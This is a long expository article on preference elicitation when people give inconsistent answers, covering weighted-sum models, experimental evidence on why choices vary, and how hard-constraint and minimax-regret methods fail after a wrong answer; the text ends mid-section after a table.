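# Preference elicitation with inconsistent human answers: why methods fail and which ones cope

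## Preference elicitation and the meaning of an inconsistent answer

Preference elicitation is the practice of learning what a person wants by asking them questions, usually so that an adviser or a piece of software can recommend something. The recommendation may concern a house to rent, a product's configuration or a financial risk. Researchers in decision analysis, marketing, operations research and artificial intelligence study it. A web shop can also infer a customer's tastes without asking, from their past purchases or those of similar customers. But Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) note in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that such methods often need a lot of data before they support a firm conclusion about one person.

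Decision theorists describe a person's wants with a utility function, which gives every option a number that is higher the more the person likes it. Anyone who had the whole function could pick the option with the highest number. People rarely have the ability or patience to supply it, and Boutilier and colleagues argue that a good recommendation seldom requires it. Preferences among unavailable options don't directly affect the choice, and neither do fine distinctions among options already known to be worse than another. Past a certain point, further questions also take more effort than the improvement in the choice is worth.

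Most of the methods discussed here are therefore incremental. They choose each question based on the answers so far, as Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*. They stop when one option is provably best, when the possible loss is small, or when the person wants to stop. A recommendation may then rest on a few answers, which leaves little to offset a wrong one.

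### Alternatives, criteria and weights

Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A person is choosing among four sandwiches. The sandwiches are the alternatives, meaning the options among which the software has to make a recommendation. Each has a score from 0 to 10 on two criteria, flavour and cheapness. (Adam and Destercke label the second criterion "price", with 10 for a very cheap sandwich.)

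The example also needs a preference model, which is the assumed form of the person's utility function. The usual choice is a weighted sum. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* that expresses how much it counts for this person, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. The utility of an alternative with scores *x₁*, *x₂* and so on is

*u*(*x*) = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + …

With two criteria, a single number specifies both weights. If flavour has weight *w*, cheapness has weight 1 − *w*. The person in the example has true weights of 0.9 for flavour and 0.1 for cheapness.

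| Sandwich | Flavour | Cheapness | Utility at flavour weight *w* | Utility at the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10*w* | 9.0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4*w* | 7.6 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4*w* | 5.4 |

Duck is the right recommendation for this person, but not for everyone. Cheese is best for flavour weights up to 0.5, ham between 0.5 and 0.7, and duck from 0.7 upwards. Fish is not best at any weight, although no other sandwich beats it on both criteria. Escamocher and colleagues would remove it before asking any questions, because under a weighted sum an alternative that is not best at any weight cannot be the person's favourite. This is safe only if the weighted sum is the right model.

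### Queries and the feasible set

The software starts without the weights, and asking people for them directly makes little sense because few could say whether flavour counts for 0.9 or 0.8 of their liking for a sandwich. Scoring whole options is not much easier. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) gives the example of liking a film "0.4 much", and favours comparisons because people find them easier to express and typically give them more consistently over time. The standard query is therefore a choice between two alternatives, such as fish and duck.

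An answer to such a query restricts the weights. If the person correctly picks fish over duck, then 4 + 4*w* must be at least 10*w*, so *w* is at most 2/3. If they correctly pick duck, *w* is at least 2/3. In general, a preference for one alternative over another constrains the hidden utility function, and when that function is linear, the constraint depends only on the differences between the two alternatives' scores (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024, *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*). Four sandwiches allow six queries, and each has its own value of *w* at which the preferred sandwich changes.

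| Query | Flavour weight at which the two tie | Better above that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese or ham | 0.5 | Ham |
| Cheese or fish | 0.625 | Fish |
| Cheese or duck | 0.643 | Duck |
| Fish or duck | 0.667 | Duck |
| Duck or ham | 0.7 | Duck |
| Fish or ham | 0.75 | Fish |

The feasible set contains every weight that agrees with all the answers given so far. Before the first question, it contains every flavour weight from 0 to 1. Each answer removes the weights on the side of a tipping point that conflicts with it. With more criteria, the set has more dimensions and each answer cuts it along a plane instead of at a point.

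Truthful answers to all six queries would narrow the flavour weight to between 0.75 and 1. There is no need to identify the true value of 0.9, because duck is best throughout that interval. The single question "duck or ham?" is enough. If the person says duck, the flavour weight is at least 0.7 and no other sandwich can beat duck. Boutilier and colleagues had this kind of efficiency in mind, and it depends entirely on that one answer being right.

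### Three ways for answers to conflict

Answers are inconsistent when no preference model of the assumed form can reproduce them all. This can happen in three ways, which differ in how many models they rule out.

The simplest inconsistency is a reversal, where the person gives two different answers to the same question. They say duck when asked "fish or duck?" at the start, and fish when asked again ten minutes later. One answer puts the flavour weight above 2/3 and the other puts it below. Software often lets a tie satisfy the constraint, as Adam and Destercke do, so the feasible set shrinks to the single value 2/3. At that value the person has no preference between the two sandwiches and might say either. If their true flavour weight is 0.9, that conclusion is quite wrong, even though the software reports no contradiction.

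In a cycle, the person answers each question only once but prefers fish to duck, duck to ham, and ham to fish. The utility of fish would have to be higher than that of duck, duck's higher than ham's, and ham's higher than fish's, which is impossible. This is true whatever scores the sandwiches have, so a more elaborate utility function would not help.

The remaining kind has no circle in it, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose the person gives just two answers:

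- fish over duck, which requires a flavour weight of at most 2/3;
- duck over ham, which requires a flavour weight of at least 0.7.

(Adam and Destercke print the second answer as ham over duck, but the bound they give for it is the one for duck over ham.) The answers form a consistent ranking, with fish first, duck second and ham third. But no flavour weight is both at most 2/3 and at least 0.7, so no weighted sum fits them.

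A weighted sum trades flavour for cheapness at the same rate everywhere on the scale. Duck has 2 more points of flavour than fish and 4 fewer of cheapness, so a person who picks fish over duck values a point of flavour at no more than 2 points of cheapness. Duck has 3 more points of flavour than ham and 7 fewer of cheapness, so a person who picks duck over ham values a point of flavour at no less than 7/3 (about 2.33) points of cheapness. No single rate meets both conditions, so no weighted sum fits both choices.

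The same contradiction has a short proof, and this kind of proof works for any number of criteria. In flavour and cheapness, fish minus duck is (−2, 4) and duck minus ham is (3, −7). If both answers hold, the weighted sum of each difference is at least zero. Five copies of the first difference plus three copies of the second must then also have a weighted sum of at least zero, but they add up to (−1, −1), whose weighted sum is −1 for every possible set of weights.

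Drawing an arrow for each answer and looking for loops finds reversals and cycles but misses this case. To detect it, a program has to test whether any weights satisfy all the inequalities together, which for a weighted sum is a routine linear programming problem. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) describes this test as the first step in robust ordinal regression, a family of methods that work with every value function compatible with a person's statements.

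Unlike a cycle, a conflict of this kind also depends on the model, so changing the model might remove it. Ordered weighted averaging, which Adam and Destercke consider, does not remove it here. This model attaches the weights to an alternative's worst and best scores instead of to named criteria, so it can penalise a sandwich for being very bad at anything. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst score, fish gets 5.2 and duck only 3. But neither duck, fish nor ham scores higher on cheapness than on flavour, so for these three the weight on the worst score has exactly the same effect as the weight on cheapness did before. Fish over duck requires the weight on the worst score to be at least 1/3, and duck over ham requires it to be at most 0.3.

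### Errors and inconsistencies

A contradiction in a person's answers does not prove that they made a mistake, and they may have made one even if their answers are consistent.

A response error is an answer that differs from what the person's own preferences imply, and the error rate is the probability of such an answer. Escamocher and colleagues use the simplest model, in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, for example 0.1, independently of the others. At that rate, a person answers ten questions without an error only about 35% of the time. We should therefore expect errors in any questionnaire of realistic length, but they may not produce contradictions.

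Suppose the person with a flavour weight of 0.9, who truly prefers duck, says "fish over duck" in a moment of inattention. This first answer has no earlier answer to contradict, but it restricts the feasible set to weights from 0 to 2/3, which excludes the true weight. Suppose the person then answers the five remaining queries correctly. The three that involve cheese produce no conflict, because ham over cheese, fish over cheese and duck over cheese together require a flavour weight of at least 0.643, and weights from 0.643 to 2/3 are still feasible. These three answers and the mistaken one are therefore consistent with one another, even though every weight that fits all four is wrong.

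Only the questions "duck or ham?" and "fish or ham?" would reveal the error, but an efficient method would skip them. Ham beats both duck and fish for every weight between 0 and 2/3, so the answers seem to be known already. Adam and Destercke note that a widely used rule for choosing questions guarantees that some weights remain after each answer, whatever the answer is. They count this as a strength, which it is when people answer correctly, but it also means that the method will never reach a contradiction, however many answers are wrong.

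Answers can also be inconsistent without any error, if the person's tastes are not a weighted sum. Suppose someone wants the cheapest sandwich with a flavour score of at least 8. Fish and duck both qualify and fish is cheaper, so they choose fish over duck. Ham does not qualify, so they choose duck over ham. No weights can fit both answers, even though the person reported their preferences faithfully each time. The assumption of a constant exchange rate between flavour and price is wrong here, because this person cares enormously about the step from 7 to 8 in flavour and hardly at all about the step from 8 to 10. Fish is the best sandwich for them, but a method built on weighted sums would have discarded it before asking the first question.

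Researchers call a mismatch like this misspecification, which occurs when the true preferences, or the true errors, do not have the form that the method assumes. Misspecification can do harm without producing a contradiction. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) studies choices between gambles. The standard model for such choices is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The paper's simulated decision maker instead follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort the probabilities. In one query, the decision maker chooses between a certain outcome of 0.01 and a gamble that yields −0.15 with probability 0.6 and 0.25 with probability 0.4. Under prospect theory, the gamble's value is 0.0046 higher than that of the certain outcome. Under expected utility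 with the same value function, it is 0.0052 lower. A method that assumes expected utility therefore uses a correct answer to exclude the true value function.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a whole elicitation under the wrong assumption. After 40 or more correctly answered queries, the method had ruled out the true value function. Other functions remained, so no contradiction revealed the error, and the financial risk estimated from them was too high. The simulation shows that correct and mutually consistent answers do not guarantee a correct result. It used one artificial decision maker, so it does not show how often the problem would occur with real people.

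An inconsistency is evidence that the answers and the model do not fit together, but it does not show which of them is wrong. Anyone with the answers can check for an inconsistency, whereas checking for an error requires the true weights, which are known only in simulations and invented examples.

Some researchers would question whether true weights exist. Hüllermeier and Słowiński compare two research traditions. Machine learning researchers usually work with large data sets from many people, assume that a random process generated the data, and treat conflicts as noise. Researchers in multiple criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research, work with a few examples from one decision maker or a small group, and either correct the inconsistencies or represent them explicitly. They also assume that people construct their preferences during the exchange rather than arriving with them.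 If so, someone who first says duck and later says fish may have made up their mind in between, and neither answer was obviously an error. The sandwich example avoids this question by stipulating the weights, as does every simulation that scores a method against a known truth.

Of the two classical approaches to elicitation, the set-based, or robust, approach treats each answer as certain, keeps only the weights in the feasible set, and recommends the alternative whose worst possible loss over that set is smallest. The Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to all the weights and updates them after each answer, so a wrong answer makes the true weights less probable without eliminating them. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) uses this approach to accommodate inconsistent answers to pairwise queries.

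## Why people give conflicting answers

How well the set-based and Bayesian approaches work with real answers depends on why people contradict themselves, because some kinds of mistake cancel out over many questions and others don't. Psychologists and economists have studied this for about a century, mostly with gambles for small sums of money, because a gamble's prizes and probabilities are known exactly. They agree that people who face the same choice twice often change their answer, but they disagree about why.

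### Random error

One explanation is that people have steady preferences but don't always judge them correctly. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone based a measurement method on this idea in 1927. A person compares the same two stimuli, such as two lights, several times. Their answers vary because of distraction, misjudgement and changes in sensitivity, so Thurstone ranked the light they picked more than half the time as brighter.

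The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee applied the idea to money at Harvard in 1949. As Moscati describes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen each saw a hand of poker dice and decided whether to bet 5 cents that they could beat it by rolling five dice. Prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The participants knew the odds and saw the same offers repeatedly. Mosteller and Nogee called a person indifferent to a bet if they accepted it half the time.

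This definition let them measure utility from the wavering itself. They gave "no change" a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 6, and a person accepts half the time when the prize is *M*. The bet is then worth the same to them as refusing it, so

(1/6) × *u*(*M*) + (5/6) × (−1) = 0,

which gives *u*(*M*) = 5. Other odds gave other points on the person's utility curve. The procedure worked for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices among more complicated bets. The predictions were less accurate than they had hoped but went in the right direction, which suggests that something stable lay behind the fluctuating answers.

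Later experiments used longer questionnaires. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had people answer 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions. When experiments repeat choices between gambles, it is fairly common for 15% to 30% of answers to change. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, people with an error rate of *e* change a fraction 2*e*(1 − *e*) of their answers, so these figures correspond to error rates of about 8% to 18%. Escamocher and colleagues use an example error rate of 0.1, which would make people change 18% of their answers and is realistic as an average.

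People don't contradict themselves at the same rate on every question. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, each four times and never twice in a row. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so that the estimate didn't depend on the answers it was meant to explain. In 81% of cases a student gave the same answer all four times, but only three students were consistent on every pair. Students contradicted themselves more often when the two gambles were closer in estimated utility, from about 1.5% of cases when one gamble was clearly better to about 50% when the two were nearly equal.

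Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a strength-of-preference effect. In the sandwich example, the person with a flavour weight of 0.9 prefers duck to cheese by 3.6 points of utility but fish to ham by only 0.6, so we should expect far more mistakes on "fish or ham?" than on "duck or cheese?".

### Varying answers on purpose

Random error is a less natural explanation when people change their answer to a question they have just answered. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people do this deliberately. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between gambles that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. Some questions were easy because one gamble was clearly better. In one hard question, the first gamble paid $1.90 on three faces and $3.85 on the fourth, while the second paid 80 cents on two faces and $4.70 on the other two.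 The experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen round of these questions, so nobody could gain by spreading their bets across rounds.

In the first part of the experiment, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, and 90% of the students contradicted themselves at least once. Those contradictions could have been mistakes or deliberate choices. In a later part, the students knew they would see each question three times in a row, yet 71% still gave different answers to at least one question. On hard questions, they took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about the time it takes to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that the students were not gathering new information before they changed their answers.

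They also asked the students for their reasons. Of the 52 students who had varied their answers in this part and gave clearly classifiable replies, 41 said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none reported a mistake. Of all students, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide for them. Shorter experiments found the same behaviour with higher stakes (13 of 26 students), with payments now or later (16 of 47) and with division of money among three people (24 of 57).

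Hedging can make sense for someone who is unsure how to value risk. If one gamble is bad by a cautious standard and the other is bad by an adventurous one, a mixture of the two is never very bad by either standard.

Agranov and Ortoleva note that their conclusion assumes the random part of a person's judgement stays fixed while the same question is repeated in a row. If that part instead changes with each repetition, random error can also explain why people change their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this plausible. They also suspect that warning people about repeated questions may lead them to vary their answers because they think the experimenter expects it.

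Their other criticism concerns the choice of questions. Agranov and Ortoleva reported that the difference in utility between two gambles predicted little once they had separated the hard questions from the easy ones. But the gambles' average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones (20 tokens were worth a dollar). Separating hard questions from easy ones had therefore already sorted them by how close the gambles were, so the utility difference could add little to the prediction.

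Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the hedging explanation directly. After the repeated choices, their 103 students could choose a mixture of the two gambles in each pair, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of getting the first gamble. If people vary their answers to get a mixture they like, someone who wants a 50% mixture should have picked each gamble in two of the four earlier choices. Students chose a 25, 50 or 75% mixture in 945 cases, and their earlier answers matched it in only 144 (15%).

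An exact match is a demanding test, because someone who tosses a fair coin before each of four answers will split them two and two only 37.5% of the time. Even so, if all 945 mixtures had come from people who randomised independently in this way, about 40% should have matched. In 581 of the 945, the student had earlier given the same answer all four times. The repeated answers varied in 716 cases, and in 352 of those the student declined a mixture when it was offered. Deliberate mixing can therefore explain at most about half of the inconsistencies in this experiment, and probably much less.

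Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't dispute that some people like to randomise when given the option. But a person using software to choose a sandwich has less reason to hedge than a student in a gambling experiment, because the software bases its one recommendation on all the answers, not on one drawn at random.

Choices seem to become difficult when the options are close in value and each has some advantage over the other. Closeness alone is not enough. Agranov and Ortoleva included a choice between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103, and no student ever wavered, although the gap was as small as those in the hard questions. Elicitation consists almost entirely of choices of the difficult kind, because there is no need to ask whether someone prefers an option that is better on every criterion.

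### Preferences that run in a circle

People can give conflicting answers through random error or hedging and still have an orderly ranking. But Amos Tversky argued in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that some people's preferences are genuinely cyclical. He used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. The chances look almost equal between neighbouring gambles, so a person may choose the larger prize. The difference in chances is obvious between the two extremes, so the same person may choose the better chance there, which completes a cycle.

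Tversky selected the eight participants in this experiment from a group of 18 because they had shown such a tendency in a preliminary session. His result shows that cycles can occur with specially designed gambles, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky looked at which gamble a person chose most often in each pair. A cycle among these majorities does not require a cyclical preference at any moment. Suppose a person is equally often in three moods, each with a perfectly orderly ranking:

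- fish, then duck, then ham;
- duck, then ham, then fish;
- ham, then fish, then duck.

Suppose someone picks fish over duck two-thirds of the time, duck over ham two-thirds of the time, and ham over fish two-thirds of the time. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three proportions can't add up to more than 2 if every answer comes from some ranking, even if the ranking changes between answers. Here they add up to exactly 2, so changing rankings could explain the answers. Regenwetter and colleagues used this limit as a stricter criterion when they reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found many of them compatible with changing but orderly preferences.

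Passing this test means that the evidence for true cycles is weaker than it seems, but it doesn't prove that preferences are orderly. Someone with a cyclical preference who answers wrongly a third of the time would produce exactly the same proportions. Ordinary mistakes also create cycles. If a person has a firm ranking of three sandwiches and answers each of the three questions wrongly with probability 0.1, their answers form a cycle 9% of the time.

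An early experiment supports this more modest interpretation. Moscati reports that the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes tried in 1955 to measure how seven music students valued records of classical music. They found so many intransitive choices that they had difficulty establishing even a simple ranking, probably because most of the students thought the records were too similar. We would expect random error to produce cycles among nearly equal options.

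### Answers that depend on the question

Better evidence for systematic inconsistency comes from asking about the same options in two different ways. Given gambles like an 80% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $20, many people choose the first, safer one but put a higher price on the second. This pattern is called preference reversal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the experiments and describes the result as quite frequent.

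Suppose someone prices a safe gamble at $4 and a risky one at $5, yet chooses the safe one. If both prices are accurate, the person's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity: they prefer the safe gamble to the risky one, value the risky one the same as $5, prefer $5 to $4, and value $4 the same as the safe gamble. The other explanation is that people have different preferences when they choose than when they price. Economists call the assumption that preferences are the same under both methods "procedure invariance". Braga notes that giving up either this assumption or transitivity would be a major departure from the traditional theory of rational choice.

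The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration of preference reversals in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the effect might disappear under proper experimental conditions, including real incentives, but in 1979 they found that it persisted. People much more often choose the safe gamble and overprice the risky one than the other way round. Random error doesn't explain this pattern well, because it should produce reversals in both directions.

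People can also give conflicting answers to questions that look more alike than choosing and pricing. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* compares pairwise choice with ranking and finds systematic differences. In the common ratio effect, for example, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This violates expected utility theory, which requires the same preference in both pairs because the probabilities in the second are a quarter of those in the first. According to the paper, asking for pairwise choices may largely cause this effect, although other violations of the theory remain when people rank the options.

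Preference elicitation relies mainly on pairwise choices, and these questions can distort people's answers. Even consistent answers may misrepresent what a person prefers, because a question can distort the answer in the same way every time.

Software can sometimes correct for a distortion whose form is known. In *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, Hines (2011) designed questions that work under both expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. This correction makes the model more complicated and is only as accurate as the theory it uses.

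### Preferences formed while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued from preference reversals and similar effects that people often have no ready-made preference to report and put one together when someone asks. The form of the question then influences the preference they put together. Hüllermeier and Słowiński attribute the same view to researchers in multiple criteria decision aiding.

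If people gradually discovered what they like, their answers should become more consistent with practice. Agranov and Ortoleva looked for this pattern and argue against the discovery explanation, because 71% of their students were still changing answers in the later part of the experiment. This is weaker evidence against Slovic's view that people construct a preference afresh each time, because they would then have no reason to become more consistent.

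People can't be making up all their preferences as they go along. Students in these experiments almost never contradicted themselves on the easy questions, whichever explanation the researchers favoured. Someone with no preferences before being asked should waver on these too. It seems more likely that people have firm views about large differences and work out the details when they have to.

People may also give conflicting answers because their preferences are incomplete, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between fish and duck should choose the fish if it becomes a few pence cheaper. If a person still can't decide after the price drops, their preference is incomplete.

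In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva ran an experiment close to this test. Participants saw lists of questions in which one option stayed the same while the other steadily improved or worsened, and in each row they could also choose to randomise. Participants should be truly indifferent in about one row per list. Most randomised in most questions, over ranges of values that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large".

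*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of such experiments, links the desire to randomise to incomplete preferences as well as to departures from expected utility. It reports that the desire appears in choices about risk, time and other people's payoffs, and is correlated across all three.

How often people decline to decide depends heavily on how they can do it. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 225 online participants a free coin toss as a third option, the participants took it in only about 5% of decisions. When the researchers offered 103 students a range of random mixtures of the two options, the students chose a mixture in 25% of cases. Choosing to randomise is also an imperfect sign of indecision, since a person with complete preferences might do it to hedge. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that incomplete preferences alone would not explain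 their results, because incompleteness does not imply that people waver more when two options are closer in value.

### Changes from one day to the next

People also change their minds. Most experiments with gambles can't detect this because they finish within an hour or two. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They were interested in software that learns moral judgements from surveys, which normally ask each question once.

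Participants judged 60 cases per session, deciding in each which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, dependants and time on the waiting list. The same six cases appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. After excluding participants who gave fewer than half of the requested responses, the researchers analysed data from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

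Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability was about 99% for cases on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial cases in the second study. The abstract gives instability in controversial cases as around 10–18%, although the averages for individual cases lie between 10% and 14%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six cases.

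The scale is easy to misread because it doesn't start from zero. In the second study, each case appeared twice per session, 20 times in all. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 59% on average, because one patient would usually be chosen more often than the other by chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of conflicting answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials for every repeated case. In the controversial cases, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1. The number of features on which two patients differed had no clear effect on consistency.

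The best predictor of stability was how close a participant judged the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to give every patient a priority score. For the controversial cases, they found a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the difference in scores. The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because the repeated cases made up a fifth of the questions in each session, and a person who wavers on a case pushes its two estimated scores closer together. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating utilities from separate questions, and they found the same pattern with gambles.

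It is harder to tell whether participants' values changed during the two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched in about 80% of possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who always applied one fixed rule, and the predictions of their models matched in 89% of cases. They take the difference between 80% and 89% as evidence that real people changed how they decided from one session to the next.

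The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Real people make random mistakes, which the simulated participants did not, and those mistakes alone would make the models from different sessions disagree more. The stability score is also ambiguous, because a person who chose one patient in 14 of 20 answers may have wavered throughout, or may have changed their mind once, after the third session, and kept the new view.

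Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence and that their samples were small and mostly American. Their participants had no personal stake in the decisions. Still, the study shows that a single survey can miss a good deal of variation in the very cases where people disagree. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in which 8–20% of participants changed their judgement about whether it is right to sacrifice some people to save others.

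### Consequences for elicitation methods

Independent mistakes are the easiest kind of inconsistency to handle. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to 2.8%. Repetition helps less when mistakes are more common. With an error rate of 40%, which is plausible when two options are nearly equal, the majority answer is still wrong 35% of the time.

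Efficient questioning makes this worse. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line. A method that has already settled the obvious comparisons will keep asking about the close ones, so its answers are less reliable than you would expect from an average error rate. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends checking the model's assumptions and the expected variability of the answers before letting software select the questions.

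Repeating a question doesn't correct systematic effects. If a pairwise question pushes people towards the safer gamble, asking it ten times produces ten matching answers and unjustified confidence in them. The software can reveal the distortion only by asking in another form, such as a ranking or a price, and the contradiction doesn't show which form is closer to the truth.

When a person's preferences really change, averaging their answers can produce a recommendation that was never right. Suppose their flavour weight is 0.9 on Monday, which makes duck the best choice, and 0.4 on Friday, which makes cheese the best. The average weight is 0.65, which makes ham the best choice, although it isn't their favourite on either day. A method that handles this has to give recent answers more influence or ask again before it makes an important recommendation.

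The hardest case for any method is a person who has no settled preference. The usual measures of success all compare a recommendation with the person's true weights, and this person may not have any. Boerstler and colleagues suggest modelling indifference explicitly, but add that this doesn't remove the moral problem, because the patients who need the kidney are not indifferent to who gets it. The stakes are lower with sandwiches. If someone's flavour weight is unsettled between 0.6 and 0.8, their answers can still rule out cheese. But there is no answer yet to whether ham or duck is better for them, and asking another question would mainly prompt them to make up their mind.

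## How hard constraints and minimax regret fail when an answer is wrong

Many elicitation methods make no allowance for inconsistent answers, whatever their cause. They treat each answer as a hard constraint, which is a condition that the weights must meet without exception. Suppose the feasible set is *W* and the person says they prefer *x* to *y*. The new feasible set is then

*W*′ = {*w* in *W* : *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) at the weights *w*}

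and the software never considers the discarded weights again. The update is quick, since each answer only adds one more inequality to a list. Adam and Destercke point out that it relies on two strong assumptions: the person never makes a mistake, and their preferences really have the assumed form.

### What one wrong answer does

In the earlier example, which Adam and Destercke title "A single error to ruin everything", the person's mistaken answer "fish over duck" leaves only flavour weights from 0 to 2/3. Later answers can only remove more weights, so no number of correct answers can bring back the true value of 0.9.

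Whether the software can detect the wrong answer depends on what it asks next. Suppose it asks "cheese or ham?" and the person correctly says ham. The flavour weight now appears to lie between 0.5 and 2/3, where ham is the best sandwich, so the software recommends ham. The two answers are consistent, so the error goes undetected, and the person gets a sandwich worth 7 to them when they could have had one worth 9.

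Suppose instead that the software asks "duck or ham?" and the person correctly says duck. That answer requires a flavour weight of at least 0.7, so the feasible set is now empty. A program will detect this only if it checks for an empty set.

If a robust method doesn't check whether the feasible set is empty, it can conclude that any sandwich is at least as good as any other. The method draws this conclusion about two sandwiches when the first scores at least as high as the second at every weight in the set. An empty set has no weight at which this condition could fail, so the method concludes both that duck is at least as good as ham and that ham is at least as good as duck. The possible loss is also undefined, because it is a maximum over an empty set, and the programmer has to supply a value. Adam and Destercke use zero in their more tolerant method to make sure it converges. With only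 hard constraints, using zero would make all four sandwiches perfect choices, each with a possible loss of zero.

A program that does check still has to decide which answer to discard. The feasible set was nonempty until the last answer, so the easiest repair is to ignore that answer. Here, this would discard the correct "duck over ham" and keep the mistaken "fish over duck".

### Why adaptive questions hide mistakes

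When an answer is wrong, software that adapts its questions usually fails without warning, because it skips the questions that could expose the mistake. Each question it asks splits the feasible set in two, and either answer keeps one of the parts, so neither can empty the set and reveal a contradiction.

A fixed questionnaire behaves differently. Suppose it asks all six questions about the four sandwiches, and the person answers each one wrongly with probability 0.1, independently. The table compares this with an adaptive method that starts with "duck or ham?" and stops as soon as one sandwich is provably best.

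| Outcome | Six fixed questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends duck | 59% | 90% |
| Reaches a contradiction | 40% | 0% |
| Recommends another sandwich without warning | 0.7% | 10% |

The adaptive method recommends duck immediately if the person's first answer is duck, and permanently rules it out if they say ham.

With six fixed questions, the software picks duck even if the person gets "fish or ham?" wrong, as long as the other five answers are correct. That mistake leaves flavour weights between 0.7 and 0.75, where duck is still best. The software can pick the wrong dish without finding a contradiction only if the person gets at least "fish or ham?" and "duck or ham?" wrong, and the six answers together fit some other flavour weight.

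The extra questions therefore turn nearly all the harmful mistakes into visible contradictions. However, they make the questionnaire several times longer, and in 40% of cases the hard constraints leave no recommendation. Even then, most of the answers are usually right and provide enough information for a good guess, but a method that treats every answer as certain can't use it.

An adaptive method can also become very precise about a wrong value. Boutilier and colleagues study questions about whether a single number in the utility function is above or below some value, which they phrase as a choice between an option and a gamble. One of their strategies always asks about the midpoint of the widest remaining interval. For the flavour weight, it would first ask whether the weight is above 0.5. Suppose the true weight is 0.9, but the person wrongly says no and then answers everything correctly.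 The next questions concern 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the person says "above" each time. After ten answers, the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.5, so it is only about 0.001 wide but 0.4 below the true weight.

The nine correct answers produce this false precision. Each one moves the interval towards the boundary that the mistake created, because the remaining weight closest to the truth lies there. Nine answers of "above" in a row should look suspicious, since this would happen only once in 512 cases if the weight were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. But a hard constraint records only which weights an answer rules out, not how surprising the answer was.

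### The chance that the true weights survive

Every wrong answer removes the true weights, so they survive *K* answers only if all *K* are correct. If errors are independent and have probability *ρ*, the chance of this is

(1 − *ρ*)^*K*.

| Error rate | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 8% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
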